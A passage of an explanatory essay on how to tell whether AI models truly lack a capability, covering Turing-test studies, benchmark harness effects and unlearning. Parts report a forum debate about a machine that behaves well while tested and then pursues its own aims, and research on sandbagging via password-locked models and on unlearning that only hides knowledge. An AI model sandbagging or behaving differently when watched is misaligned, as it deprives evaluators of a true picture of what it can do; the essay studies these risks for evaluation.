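The systems failed mainly because of their delivery. Their rhythm was too regular, they stressed words weakly or stressed the wrong ones, and they rarely hesitated or breathed audibly. Raters scored them close to people for logical coherence and for remembering what had come earlier in the conversation. These systems date from 2025, so the result may not hold for later ones, but it shows that a machine can follow a conversation about as well as a person and still be easy to recognise. Listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, and those least familiar 64.2%.

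### Learning limits from human choices

A model can also pick up the effects of human limits from records of what people did. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices made by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. According to the journal version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of training better than existing cognitive models did. It could also predict choices when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure.

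In one of these experiments, the two-step task, people make two choices in a row, and the first affects which options come next. Some people plan using their understanding of how the steps connect. Others mostly repeat choices that were rewarded before, which is a worse strategy, and many do a bit of both. When Centaur does the task by itself, it produces a similar spread of strategies.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur reproduces this pattern but denies that Centaur shares the human limits behind the pattern. People can hold about three or four items in working memory, and these fade and interfere with one another. Centaur reads from a context window, the text a language model can use at once, which is not limited to so few items and has no such fading or interference. This criticism is based on how the model is built rather than on its results in a memory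 test.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Any serious theory of human memory rules out certain results, such as people remembering long lists of words better than short ones, or memories becoming easier to recall as time passes. The paper argues that Centaur, by contrast, could fit data from any kind of behaviour, human or not. Its success in predicting people therefore does not show that it works as they do.

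None of this makes Centaur a bad predictor, but it matters for claims that a model lacks a capability. Suppose Centaur is given a list of twelve words and omits the ones people tend to forget. The omitted words are still in its context window. Its answer may accurately predict what a person would recall but reveal very little about what the model could recall under another prompt or after further training.

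### What the text contains and what the observer notices

An observer might fail to tell a machine from a person because their outputs don't differ, or because they differ in ways the observer doesn't use. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Beyond pass or fail*, using "encoding" for the information in a text about who or what wrote it, and "readout" for an observer's use of that information.

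The texts were answers to questions about what characters are thinking or doing in Strange Stories, short scenes that involve deception, irony or misunderstanding. The researchers kept only correct answers and paired each AI answer with a human one, which gave 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5. The interrogators were 3,824 people, who each saw one pair and had to identify either the AI answer or the human one. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also served as interrogators, each judging answers from its own model generation.

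The study measured their success with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of favouring one response. Let *H* be the proportion of interrogators who chose the first answer when it was the right one, and *F* the proportion who chose the first answer when it was the wrong one. Then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. If people choose the first answer equally often in both cases, d′ is 0, however fond of first answers they are. Without any such habit, being right 55% of the time gives a d′ of about 0.25, 75% gives 1.35 and 85% gives 2.07. A negative value means that the interrogators tended to get it backwards.

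| Interrogators | AI answers from | d′ when finding the AI answer | d′ when finding the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5's answers much harder to spot than GPT-4's. When they had to find the human answer, they did only slightly better than chance. To see how much evidence of their source the answers still contained, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, on twelve features of the text. These included length, typing errors, repetition, punctuation and tone, all cues that interrogators had mentioned when explaining their choices. The classifier separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-5's answers were a little more like human ones, but they still contained most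 of the evidence that distinguished them.

Human interrogators seem to have looked for the wrong signs. GPT-4's answers were longer than human ones, and interrogators kept giving weight to length when GPT-5's answers no longer stood out by their length. The new signs were dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors. GPT-5 used both signs to identify AI answers when it was the interrogator, as did people who often used chatbots, at least when asked to find the AI answer.

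The comparison favours the classifier because it learned from labelled pairs, while each person made one judgement with no practice. Its accuracy also applies only to answers like these. Nobody had asked the models to write like people, and telling them to make typing errors and use less punctuation might defeat this classifier.

Even so, the experiment shows why a claim that a machine is indistinguishable from a human has to name the observer. Most people found GPT-5's answers hard to recognise, but a logistic regression identified the same answers much more easily. A finer discriminator can imitate a coarser one, so one careful observer's success still counts even if many casual observers fail. But that success does not show that GPT-5 lacks a capability. Every answer in the study was correct, so a classifier that used commas to tell them apart provided no evidence about whether GPT-5 was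 worse than people at understanding the stories.

GPT-5 was also better at telling the answers apart than at explaining its choices. It named many of the features that predicted its choices, but often got their direction wrong. For example, it said it treated greater detail as a sign of AI, but it tended to judge more detailed answers to be human. People chose less accurately, but their explanations matched their choices more closely. A claim that GPT-5 is above or below human level would therefore have to specify the task.

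### Block's machine

Even perfectly matched outputs might come from very different capabilities. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. Whatever the interrogator types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its programmers thought of all the replies in advance, so Block concluded that it could pass a Turing test without being intelligent.

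Within the hour, the machine answers sums correctly, and its answers change when the numbers change. If capability is defined only by results, it is hard to deny that the machine can do those sums. After the hour is up, a person can go on to the next question, but the machine has nothing left to print. An evaluator who saw only the first hour would credit it with a general ability that it doesn't have.

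The usual reply is that no such table could exist. Suppose an interrogator has just a million sensible messages to choose from at each turn, which is surely far too few. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, the interrogator typically sent about eleven messages. A table for such a game would need a million to the eleventh power, or 10^66, entries, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms.

This reply works for open conversation, because any machine small enough to build that does well in long and varied conversations must be working out many of its answers somehow. A limit on storage therefore helps the case for parity by ruling out one way of matching people without sharing their abilities. But it leaves many other ways open. Centaur, for example, can match human choices without a human memory. The reply also fails for narrow enough tasks, where looking up the answers is practical,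 as the table of shortest solutions to the Rubik's cube shows.

### An observer with almost unlimited resources

If indistinguishability depends on the observer, one could try to define it for an extremely powerful observer. *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, does this with a "strong form" of the Turing test. The post assumes that for any human *H* there is a machine *m*(*H*) whose outputs no detector can statistically distinguish from *H*'s. The detector may be any combination of people and machines that uses at most 10^30 computing operations. It can compare many copies of *H* and *m*(*H*) over about a year of life, in different starting states such as sleepy, energetic or slightly drunk.

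The post supports the assumption with the usual argument for parity in principle, then uses it to derive a way to make AI safe. Suppose we replaced everyone in the world with their machine copies, one at a time, starting with heads of government. If any replacement changed how events were likely to turn out, the rest of the world would have detected the copy, which contradicts the assumption. A world run by the copies should therefore turn out as it would have under people.

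The derivation also has gaps. If a human brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, eight billion people would reach the detector's limit on operations in less than two days, so the rest of the world is too large to serve as the detector. The author expects a much smaller detector around each person to be enough, but concedes that this makes the proof less clean. Differences too small to detect in one replacement could also add up over billions of replacements.

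Commenters raised the more basic objection that a machine cleverer than a human could work out that it was being tested, behave like the human until the test was over, and then pursue its own aims. One commenter compared the test to a trustworthiness test for bank tellers, which may work on ordinary applicants but which skilled con artists will pass before stealing the money later. The same commenter argued that if a developer trains a very powerful system and then tries to limit it to human level, a Turing test cannot distinguish between "something you've successfully hobbled, and something which is hiding its strength".

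The author replied that such a machine would fail the strong form, because the definition covers all circumstances and the machine's outputs would differ from the human's when nobody was looking. On this view, the strong form is a mathematical criterion, like the centre of mass of a building, and not a procedure that anyone has to carry out. A machine that met it would also share the human's faults. If *H* would betray an employer with a certain probability, *m*(*H*) would do so with the same probability.

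This is consistent, but it concedes the objection as far as evaluators are concerned, because they need to know whether a system meets the criterion before they release it, and they have only its behaviour so far. As one commenter put it, the point of a test is to do it before it matters. A bank teller who steals has failed a test of honesty, but the bank finds out too late to prevent the theft.

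The author also suggested a more practical approach, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate humans, using data produced by a more powerful system, and limits the new model's number of parameters. The author argued that the smallest model that mimics a human would have no room for exotic behaviour such as a hidden plan. This is the most promising part of the proposal because, unlike deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, it would limit the machine itself. But no general method exists for finding the smallest program that produces a given behaviour, and a small model can still exceed people at some things, just as a pocket calculator is much better at sums despite having far fewer parts than a brain.

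## Failures caused by the test rather than the machine

Evaluators sometimes test a machine in a way that accidentally limits its performance, then mistake that limit for an inability. This can happen even when the machine performs as well as it can. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well on people. Dogs clearly have some intelligence, but the dog would probably score zero, at least partly because it cannot read or write.

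Psychologists who study infants and animals have dealt with this problem for decades. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When experimenters showed infants some objects resting on a surface and others floating in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. They apparently knew something about gravity that their handling of toys didn't show.

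A fairer test can also confirm that a capability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around people do not learn to speak, but this might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. To rule this out, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the language's grammar.

### Matching conditions for people and machines

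In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should take the same care with machines. People and machines work under different constraints, so they may perform differently even when their underlying competence is similar. Firestone describes several image recognition experiments in which matching the constraints changed the conclusion.

Adversarial images are pictures that someone has altered very slightly so that a machine mislabels them. People usually cannot see the alteration, and some researchers concluded that machines process images very differently from people. But a machine receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person sees the screen through eyes that lose fine detail. Elsayed and colleagues gave several image-recognition networks a simulated retina and looked for alterations that still fooled them. To make these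 networks call a cat a dog, the researchers had to add doglike features that people could see too, and people who saw the picture only briefly also called it a dog.

Zhou and Firestone instead gave people a limit that machines have. An image-recognition network had confidently labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". The network had to pick from a fixed list of labels, so it could not describe the pattern as striped bars on a swirling background. When people had to choose from the same sort of list, their choices matched the network's more often than chance would predict.

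A fair comparison sometimes needs different test materials for humans and machines. Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the piece shrinks past a critical size. Networks' accuracy fell gradually, which suggested that they recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. However, Ullman and colleagues had selected the pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected pieces by testing networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply.

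Firestone also describes a failure that he could not blame on the test. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million examples. People and networks chose between the same two answers, the images were very simple, and even ducklings can learn similar tasks. Firestone concluded that these networks probably did lack the ability, though he allowed that some other test might yet reveal it. His conclusion does not extend to current models, because these were 2018 networks in which information passes only once from input to output.

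### Anthropocentric bias

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "anthropocentric bias" for judging language models by human standards without good reason, and for refusing to accept that a competence could be genuine but unlike ours. They think researchers are so anxious to avoid the opposite mistake of crediting models with human qualities too easily that they question a model's successes much more readily than its failures.

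Their first type of bias is auxiliary oversight, the tendency to assume that a model lacks a competence if it fails a test of it. This overlooks auxiliary factors, which affect the result but are not part of the competence. A nervous student may fail an exam on a subject she knows well. An animal may fail the mirror test, which requires it to respond to a mark on its own body, because it does not care about removing the mark.

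The other type, mechanistic chauvinism, is the tendency to dismiss a model's successes by assuming that it lacks genuine competence if its method differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf use addition as an example. A model that had only memorised a table of sums would be no more competent than Block's machine, but one that had learned a general method would be competent even if no person adds that way.

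The philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a related bias in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. He calls it anthropofabulation, which means scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of what people can do. Firestone gives the example of comparing a skilled person in favourable conditions with a machine in unfavourable ones.

### Instructions, examples and time to think

In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with nested clauses. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", for instance, "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys", despite the other nouns in between. People did better than the models on the hardest sentences, which suggested that the models could not handle this kind of grammar.

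Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people in the experiment had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given no examples, as Millière and Rathkopf recount. When he gave language models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen. He also reanalysed the original human data and found that people may not have done better than chance on the difficult sentences at first.

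In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied a different obstacle, the extra work a question can require beyond the skill it is meant to test. One way to test whether a model knows English grammar is to show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask for the number of the better sentence. The model then has to understand the question, compare the sentences and answer in the right format. Hu and Frank also used a method without these demands, measuring the probability the model gave to each sentence and counting the model correct if the grammatical one was more probable. Models often scored higher with this second method, and the gap was largest for those with fewer parameters and less training. Evaluators who only asked questions would therefore have underestimated the grammar of small models the most, and might have concluded that grammar appears only in large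 ones.

Work from 2025 found that the amount of computation a model may do before it answers has a similar effect. Many models now write out a chain of reasoning first, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that letting a model write a longer one raised its scores on difficult maths and science questions. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal calculations without writing anything down. In an example Millière and Rathkopf give, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars but then needs larger jars, and the model has to fill in what was too big. After a few repetitions its top answer was "jars", which is wrong, but after more repetitions it was "glow sticks". The question and the model's parameters stayed the same, so the early failure did not show that the model could not work out the answer.

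A model can also fail a test because a worse method interferes with a correct one it has learned. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network first memorised answers and then developed a general method, but its results on new sums stayed poor until further training removed the memorised answers. An evaluator who saw only those results could not have known that the network already had the general method. Researchers had to examine the network's internal workings to find it, because a fairer question would not have helped.

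### Puzzles that were too long or had no solution

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that reason in writing before they answer. They used four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The models coped with small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they had room for more, and giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Many commentators took this as proof that such models do not really reason.

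Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with an AI model, Claude Opus. He objected that the models had to list every move. A tower of *n* disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767, and with enough disks the list is longer than the model can produce. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one that worked. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that holds three. The Apple researchers had counted every such puzzle as a failure by the model.

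The objection about the river crossings was right. Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* using only solvable puzzles, and a model solved some with more than 100 pairs. The objection about length was only partly right. In the same study, the model still went wrong on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when it only had to give a few moves at a time. Eight disks take 255 moves, which fit easily within the model's output limit. Writing a program that solves the puzzle doesn't show that a model can carry out the moves either, because the tasks are different and programs for this puzzle are so common that the model may be remembering one.

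The reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure step by step, even when they knew it, so that part of Apple's finding held up. This does not show that they could not reason, because Apple's study had no human comparison group, and most people would surely make a mistake somewhere in a list of 1,023 moves.

The unsolvable river crossings are an extreme example of a wrong answer key. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine well-known AI tests, mostly about social situations, morality and humour. On average, people agreed with the answer key only 69.7% of the time. When asked whether a remark was supportive, they agreed with it 45% of the time, less often than if they had tossed a coin. A model that "failed" this test might have been answering as most people do. Ying and colleagues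 deliberately chose subjective topics, so their figures are little evidence about the answer keys of maths or programming tests.

### When it is fair to blame the test

Someone who wants to defend a machine can always find fault with the test. Even after the machine has failed with ten prompts, they can blame the prompts and ask for an eleventh. If every such excuse were acceptable, no failure would count as evidence that a machine lacks a capability.

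Blaming the test for a machine's failure is legitimate under two conditions. Whoever blames the test must name a specific change to it and predict that the machine will succeed with that change. The people the machine is compared with must also get the same allowance.

The first condition means the excuse can be proved wrong. Anyone who blamed a chimpanzee's vocal tract for its lack of language had to expect Nim to do well at signing. He did not, which made the original failure much stronger evidence. Lampinen's excuse passed the same kind of test, because the models improved when he gave them examples. If nobody has tried the change, the excuse leaves the question open and gives no reason to think the machine has the capability.

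The change also has to leave the machine more or less as it was. Firestone describes networks that labelled a picture of a cat with elephant skin "elephant", going by texture where people go by shape. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on a new set of pictures in which texture was no guide, and these networks went by shape. This shows that networks of this design can learn to use shape, but it is much weaker evidence that the original networks already could.

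The second condition prevents the defender from giving the machine the answer. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzle games, has published software that replays the moves of human players. A model that used it could get a perfect score on the published games, as could a person with a list of the winning moves, but the score wouldn't show that either was good at puzzles. The allowance can take different forms for humans and machines. Psychologists who study learning, for example, reward rats with water, children with stickers and adults with money, because they value different things.

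It can be hard to decide whether people and models have been given equivalent help on a test. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled puzzles required counting along the alphabet, which language models do badly unless they can run a program to do it. Anyone can test this explanation by letting a model run programs, but that is a much more powerful aid than the printed alphabet people looked back at to solve the puzzles. Numbering the letters for the model would be a closer match, because the model would no longer have to count but would still have to find the analogy.

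Millière and Rathkopf would settle such cases by looking at what causes the failure. They count a demand as auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds at the skill in question. The principle is sensible, but applying it requires knowing which parts those are.

### Two scores for the same model

ARC Prize released a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules, or even what counts as winning. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs:

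score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions that a good human player took and *a* is the number the machine took. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and a machine that beats *h* can earn a small bonus. A machine that finished every level with twice as many actions as *h* would score only 25%, so a low score can mean that it solved the games slowly. In March, however, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize stops a run at about five times the human number of actions, and a machine that finished every level just within that limit would still score about 4%. The models of March were therefore failing to finish most levels at all.

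People see the grid as a coloured picture, but the models receive it as text, so they may have failed because they could not make out what was in it. ARC Prize rejected this explanation because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, so it could evidently read the grid in that game. On another game it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness, and that failure remained unexplained. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) still attributes results on ARC-AGI-3 to perception rather than planning, and success on one game cannot rule this out for the others.

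OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes part of a model's low score to the test harness. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and short notes but not the thinking behind them. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises older material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

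François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. The headline comparison was less sound because Opus 5's record of 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026) came from the official test on unpublished games, while Sol's 38.3% came from the public ones.

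In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with both kinds of harness and published the results on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
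| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. It provides all the information needed to solve each game, but between actions the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserved the private reasoning between actions and compacted the record when it became long. Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. These scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the harness made a large difference at every level. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort on the Standard one.

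ARC Prize treats scores from the Standard harness as comparable because every model gets the same interface, so differences in score are more likely to come from the models. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake, and gives the proper comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

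However, a test that compares two models fairly may not compare a model fairly with a person. The people who played these games for ARC Prize could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, but on the Standard harness Astra could remember only the thoughts it had written down. Letting it keep its reasoning gave it an ability people already had, much as Lampinen's prompt gave models the practice that people had received. OpenAI had also named the change in July, before ARC Prize published Astra's scores. This excuse meets both conditions, so the 62.7% does not show that Astra was unable to solve the remaining games.

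Neither harness matches the human conditions exactly. The human players had no scratch pad, and nobody knows how much more Astra's preserved reasoning contains than a person would remember. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a harness that let it write and run programs, and Astra built a maze solver for one game. The human players had no such tool, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together. The Standard harness measures how well a model decides what to write down when its notes are all it will have, which is useful to know but is a narrower skill than working out an unfamiliar game.

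The human score can also be misread. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human action count for each level comes only from players who completed that level. OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games. Anyone who took 100% as an ordinary person's score would be overestimating human performance, a mistake called anthropofabulation, and might say that a model lacked a human ability when it was playing better than most people.

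On the Provider Adapter harness with maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not claim that Astra could learn any skill as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

### From one old model to "AI"

In these cases, the models or the tests improved within months. Academic papers take longer to appear, and readers may take their results as evidence about whatever AI systems exist at the time of reading. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated a language model. They measured how far the models in each paper were behind the best model available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score.

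Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about nine months later. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Some of it arose because researchers tested a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini, when the same company already offered a stronger one.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of the test, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. The median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index. The gap may be smaller in these papers because authors who record their dates are also more careful about which models they test. The estimated dates may also be too late, which would make the models in the other papers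 look more outdated than they were.

The way papers describe their results is a more serious problem. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Among papers on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts disclosed whether the researchers had turned this reasoning on. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a failure resulted from this setting, as it partly did for Sol.

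Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models or better settings, so they do not know how many of the reported failures would disappear. They give an invented example of a medical study that tests one small model, GPT-4o mini, without reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract states that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract may reasonably conclude that current AI systems cannot diagnose patients, which the study did not show.

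## Telling "does not" from "cannot" in an aligned AI

A completely fair test can still mislead if the developer has trained the model not to do what is being tested. Most language models on the market have had such training. They refuse to help with a burglary, avoid insults and usually say that they are machines. This behaviour is aligned, meaning that it matches what developers and users intend. A model's refusal to help with a burglary is weak evidence that it cannot help, because developers train it to refuse whether or not it can.

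### What alignment training changes

When developers train a model on people's preferences, they adjust its parameters to make the preferred answers more probable. The preferences concern only the answers, so two different changes inside the model can earn the same reward. If the training penalises advice on picking locks, the model could stop giving it because its parameters lost what they stored about locks, or because it kept all of that knowledge and learned to recognise such requests and decline.

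Jain and colleagues argued that safety training often leaves a model's capabilities in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, summarises their view as being that the training adds a "wrapper" around those capabilities. Harding and Sharadin's claim that preference training suppresses harmful capabilities is consistent with this view.

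A poor test result can therefore have three explanations. The model may never have learned the capability, or it may have learned it and lost it in later training. It may also still have the capability, but training has stopped it from showing it. For example, a quiz on when the World Health Organization was founded (1948) would not distinguish a model that never learned the date from one that lost it or one that still stores it but avoids giving it.

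Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. If the true date had been 1949 instead, a model from which the date had really gone should have ended up with the same parameters, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, let *Y* be the correct answer, θ the parameters after the original training and *U*(θ) the parameters after the attempt at removal. Removal is complete if and only if

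I(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no help in guessing the other. By this standard, a removed fact and one the model never learned leave the finished model in the same condition. What matters for an absence claim is whether the parameters still hold the answer.

### Password-locked models

When a model fails a test, researchers rarely know what it could have done. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) used models whose abilities were known. The researchers trained capable models with about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In most tasks, the weaker model had 1 billion parameters. Anyone testing the trained model without the password would see roughly the weaker model's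 results.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the good performance without using the password. On programming and mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single worked solution often recovered most of it. On a standard set of multiple-choice questions, recovery took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution does. Training on one subject also restored performance in others, sometimes even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

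One worked solution is too little training to teach a model to program, so a large improvement after it is good evidence that the model already had the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues rely on the same point when they define a capability. They say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. In a test of whether a model knows French words, for example, the prompt may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary.

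Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations. Locked models trained on a mediocre model's solutions surpassed that model but often stayed well below their own hidden level. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards the correct answers. This worked well for programming when the locked model sometimes succeeded without the password. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that hardly ever solved a problem, so there was little to reward. An evaluator who tried only this method on the mathematics problems could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

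The password is also a fairly simple lock. The researchers trained most of the models to do well before adding it, which may have left the good performance unusually easy to recover. To check this, they trained some very small models from scratch in the locked state. These took two to four times as many examples to unlock, which was still a small number. A capability that training has suppressed in a more complicated way might be harder to recover.

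### Can testers detect sandbagging?

Greenblatt and colleagues designed the locked models partly to stand in for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They compare sandbagging to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions from regulators. In that case the company did the hiding, but researchers also worry that a model might underperform for reasons of its own.

The experiments suggest that testers who can retrain a model on good examples can often recover its hidden performance, even without knowing that there is a password. Testers who can only send prompts may never find a prompt that unlocks it.

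If a model's score jumps after four examples, the earlier score was too low, but that does not show that the model was sandbagging. The examples might instead have cleared up a misunderstanding about the format, as a few examples did in Lampinen's grammar test. If the score stays the same, the tester has some evidence against sandbagging, but less when the suspected skill is beyond anyone who could write the demonstrations. A mediocre chess player, for example, cannot supply the games that would bring out a grandmaster's play. The experiments also did not cover models that developers had deliberately made hard to retrain, or models that recognise tests and change their behaviour.

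### How much "forgotten" knowledge came back

Unlearning is further training meant to delete chosen knowledge from a finished model. Developers would like to use it to remove dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. After unlearning, a model may do badly on questions about the subject, which looks like success. But if a tester retrains the model on that subject and it does well again, the retraining might have either revived the old knowledge or taught it afresh.

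Deeb and Roger found a way to tell "does not" from "cannot". They applied unlearning to a set of facts, divided the set into five parts, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts as independent as possible, so that learning the date of one battle would not reveal the date of another. If the model recovers dates that were not in the retraining, it must have stored them all along.

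The main experiments used Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, and three unlearning methods. One trained the model to make the facts less probable, one disrupted its internal activity when the subject came up, and one trained it on wrong answers. The retraining used 628 questions and the test 157. Deeb and Roger measured the result as

recovery rate = *a*ᵤ / *a*ₒ

where *a*ᵤ is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back facts after retraining and *a*ₒ is the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method, provided that the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. Most of the facts had been hidden rather than removed.

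Deeb and Roger found one exception when they fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays for imaginary people and then tried to remove them. Two of the three removal methods gave recovery rates below 35%, and guessing alone would give roughly a quarter or more because the questions were multiple-choice. The facts may really have been removed, perhaps because fine-tuning had stored them only superficially. Unlearning can apparently work on something a model learned last, but this is less useful than removing what it learned in pretraining.

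Low recovery can also mean that the search missed knowledge the model still has. Deeb and Roger tested their method on a model known to have hidden knowledge. They taught it invented birthdays until it was 98% accurate, then trained a different set of its layers to hide some of them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%. The method worked well here, but they point out that it could fail if a model hid each fact in a separate place.

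*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about two unlearning methods. Rewording a question or putting five examples in the prompt sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold. Training on unrelated material restored almost all of the original performance. Unrelated material cannot teach the unlearned facts, so the recovery is even clearer evidence that they had stayed in the model.

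These methods work for facts but less well for skills. Deeb and Roger say that their test could not show whether a model had unlearned how to program, because practice on some programs helps with others. Deception has the same problem. If a model lied badly, then told a new lie well after training on a hundred successful ones, the training might have uncovered a skill it already had or taught it that skill.

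### Models that never saw the material

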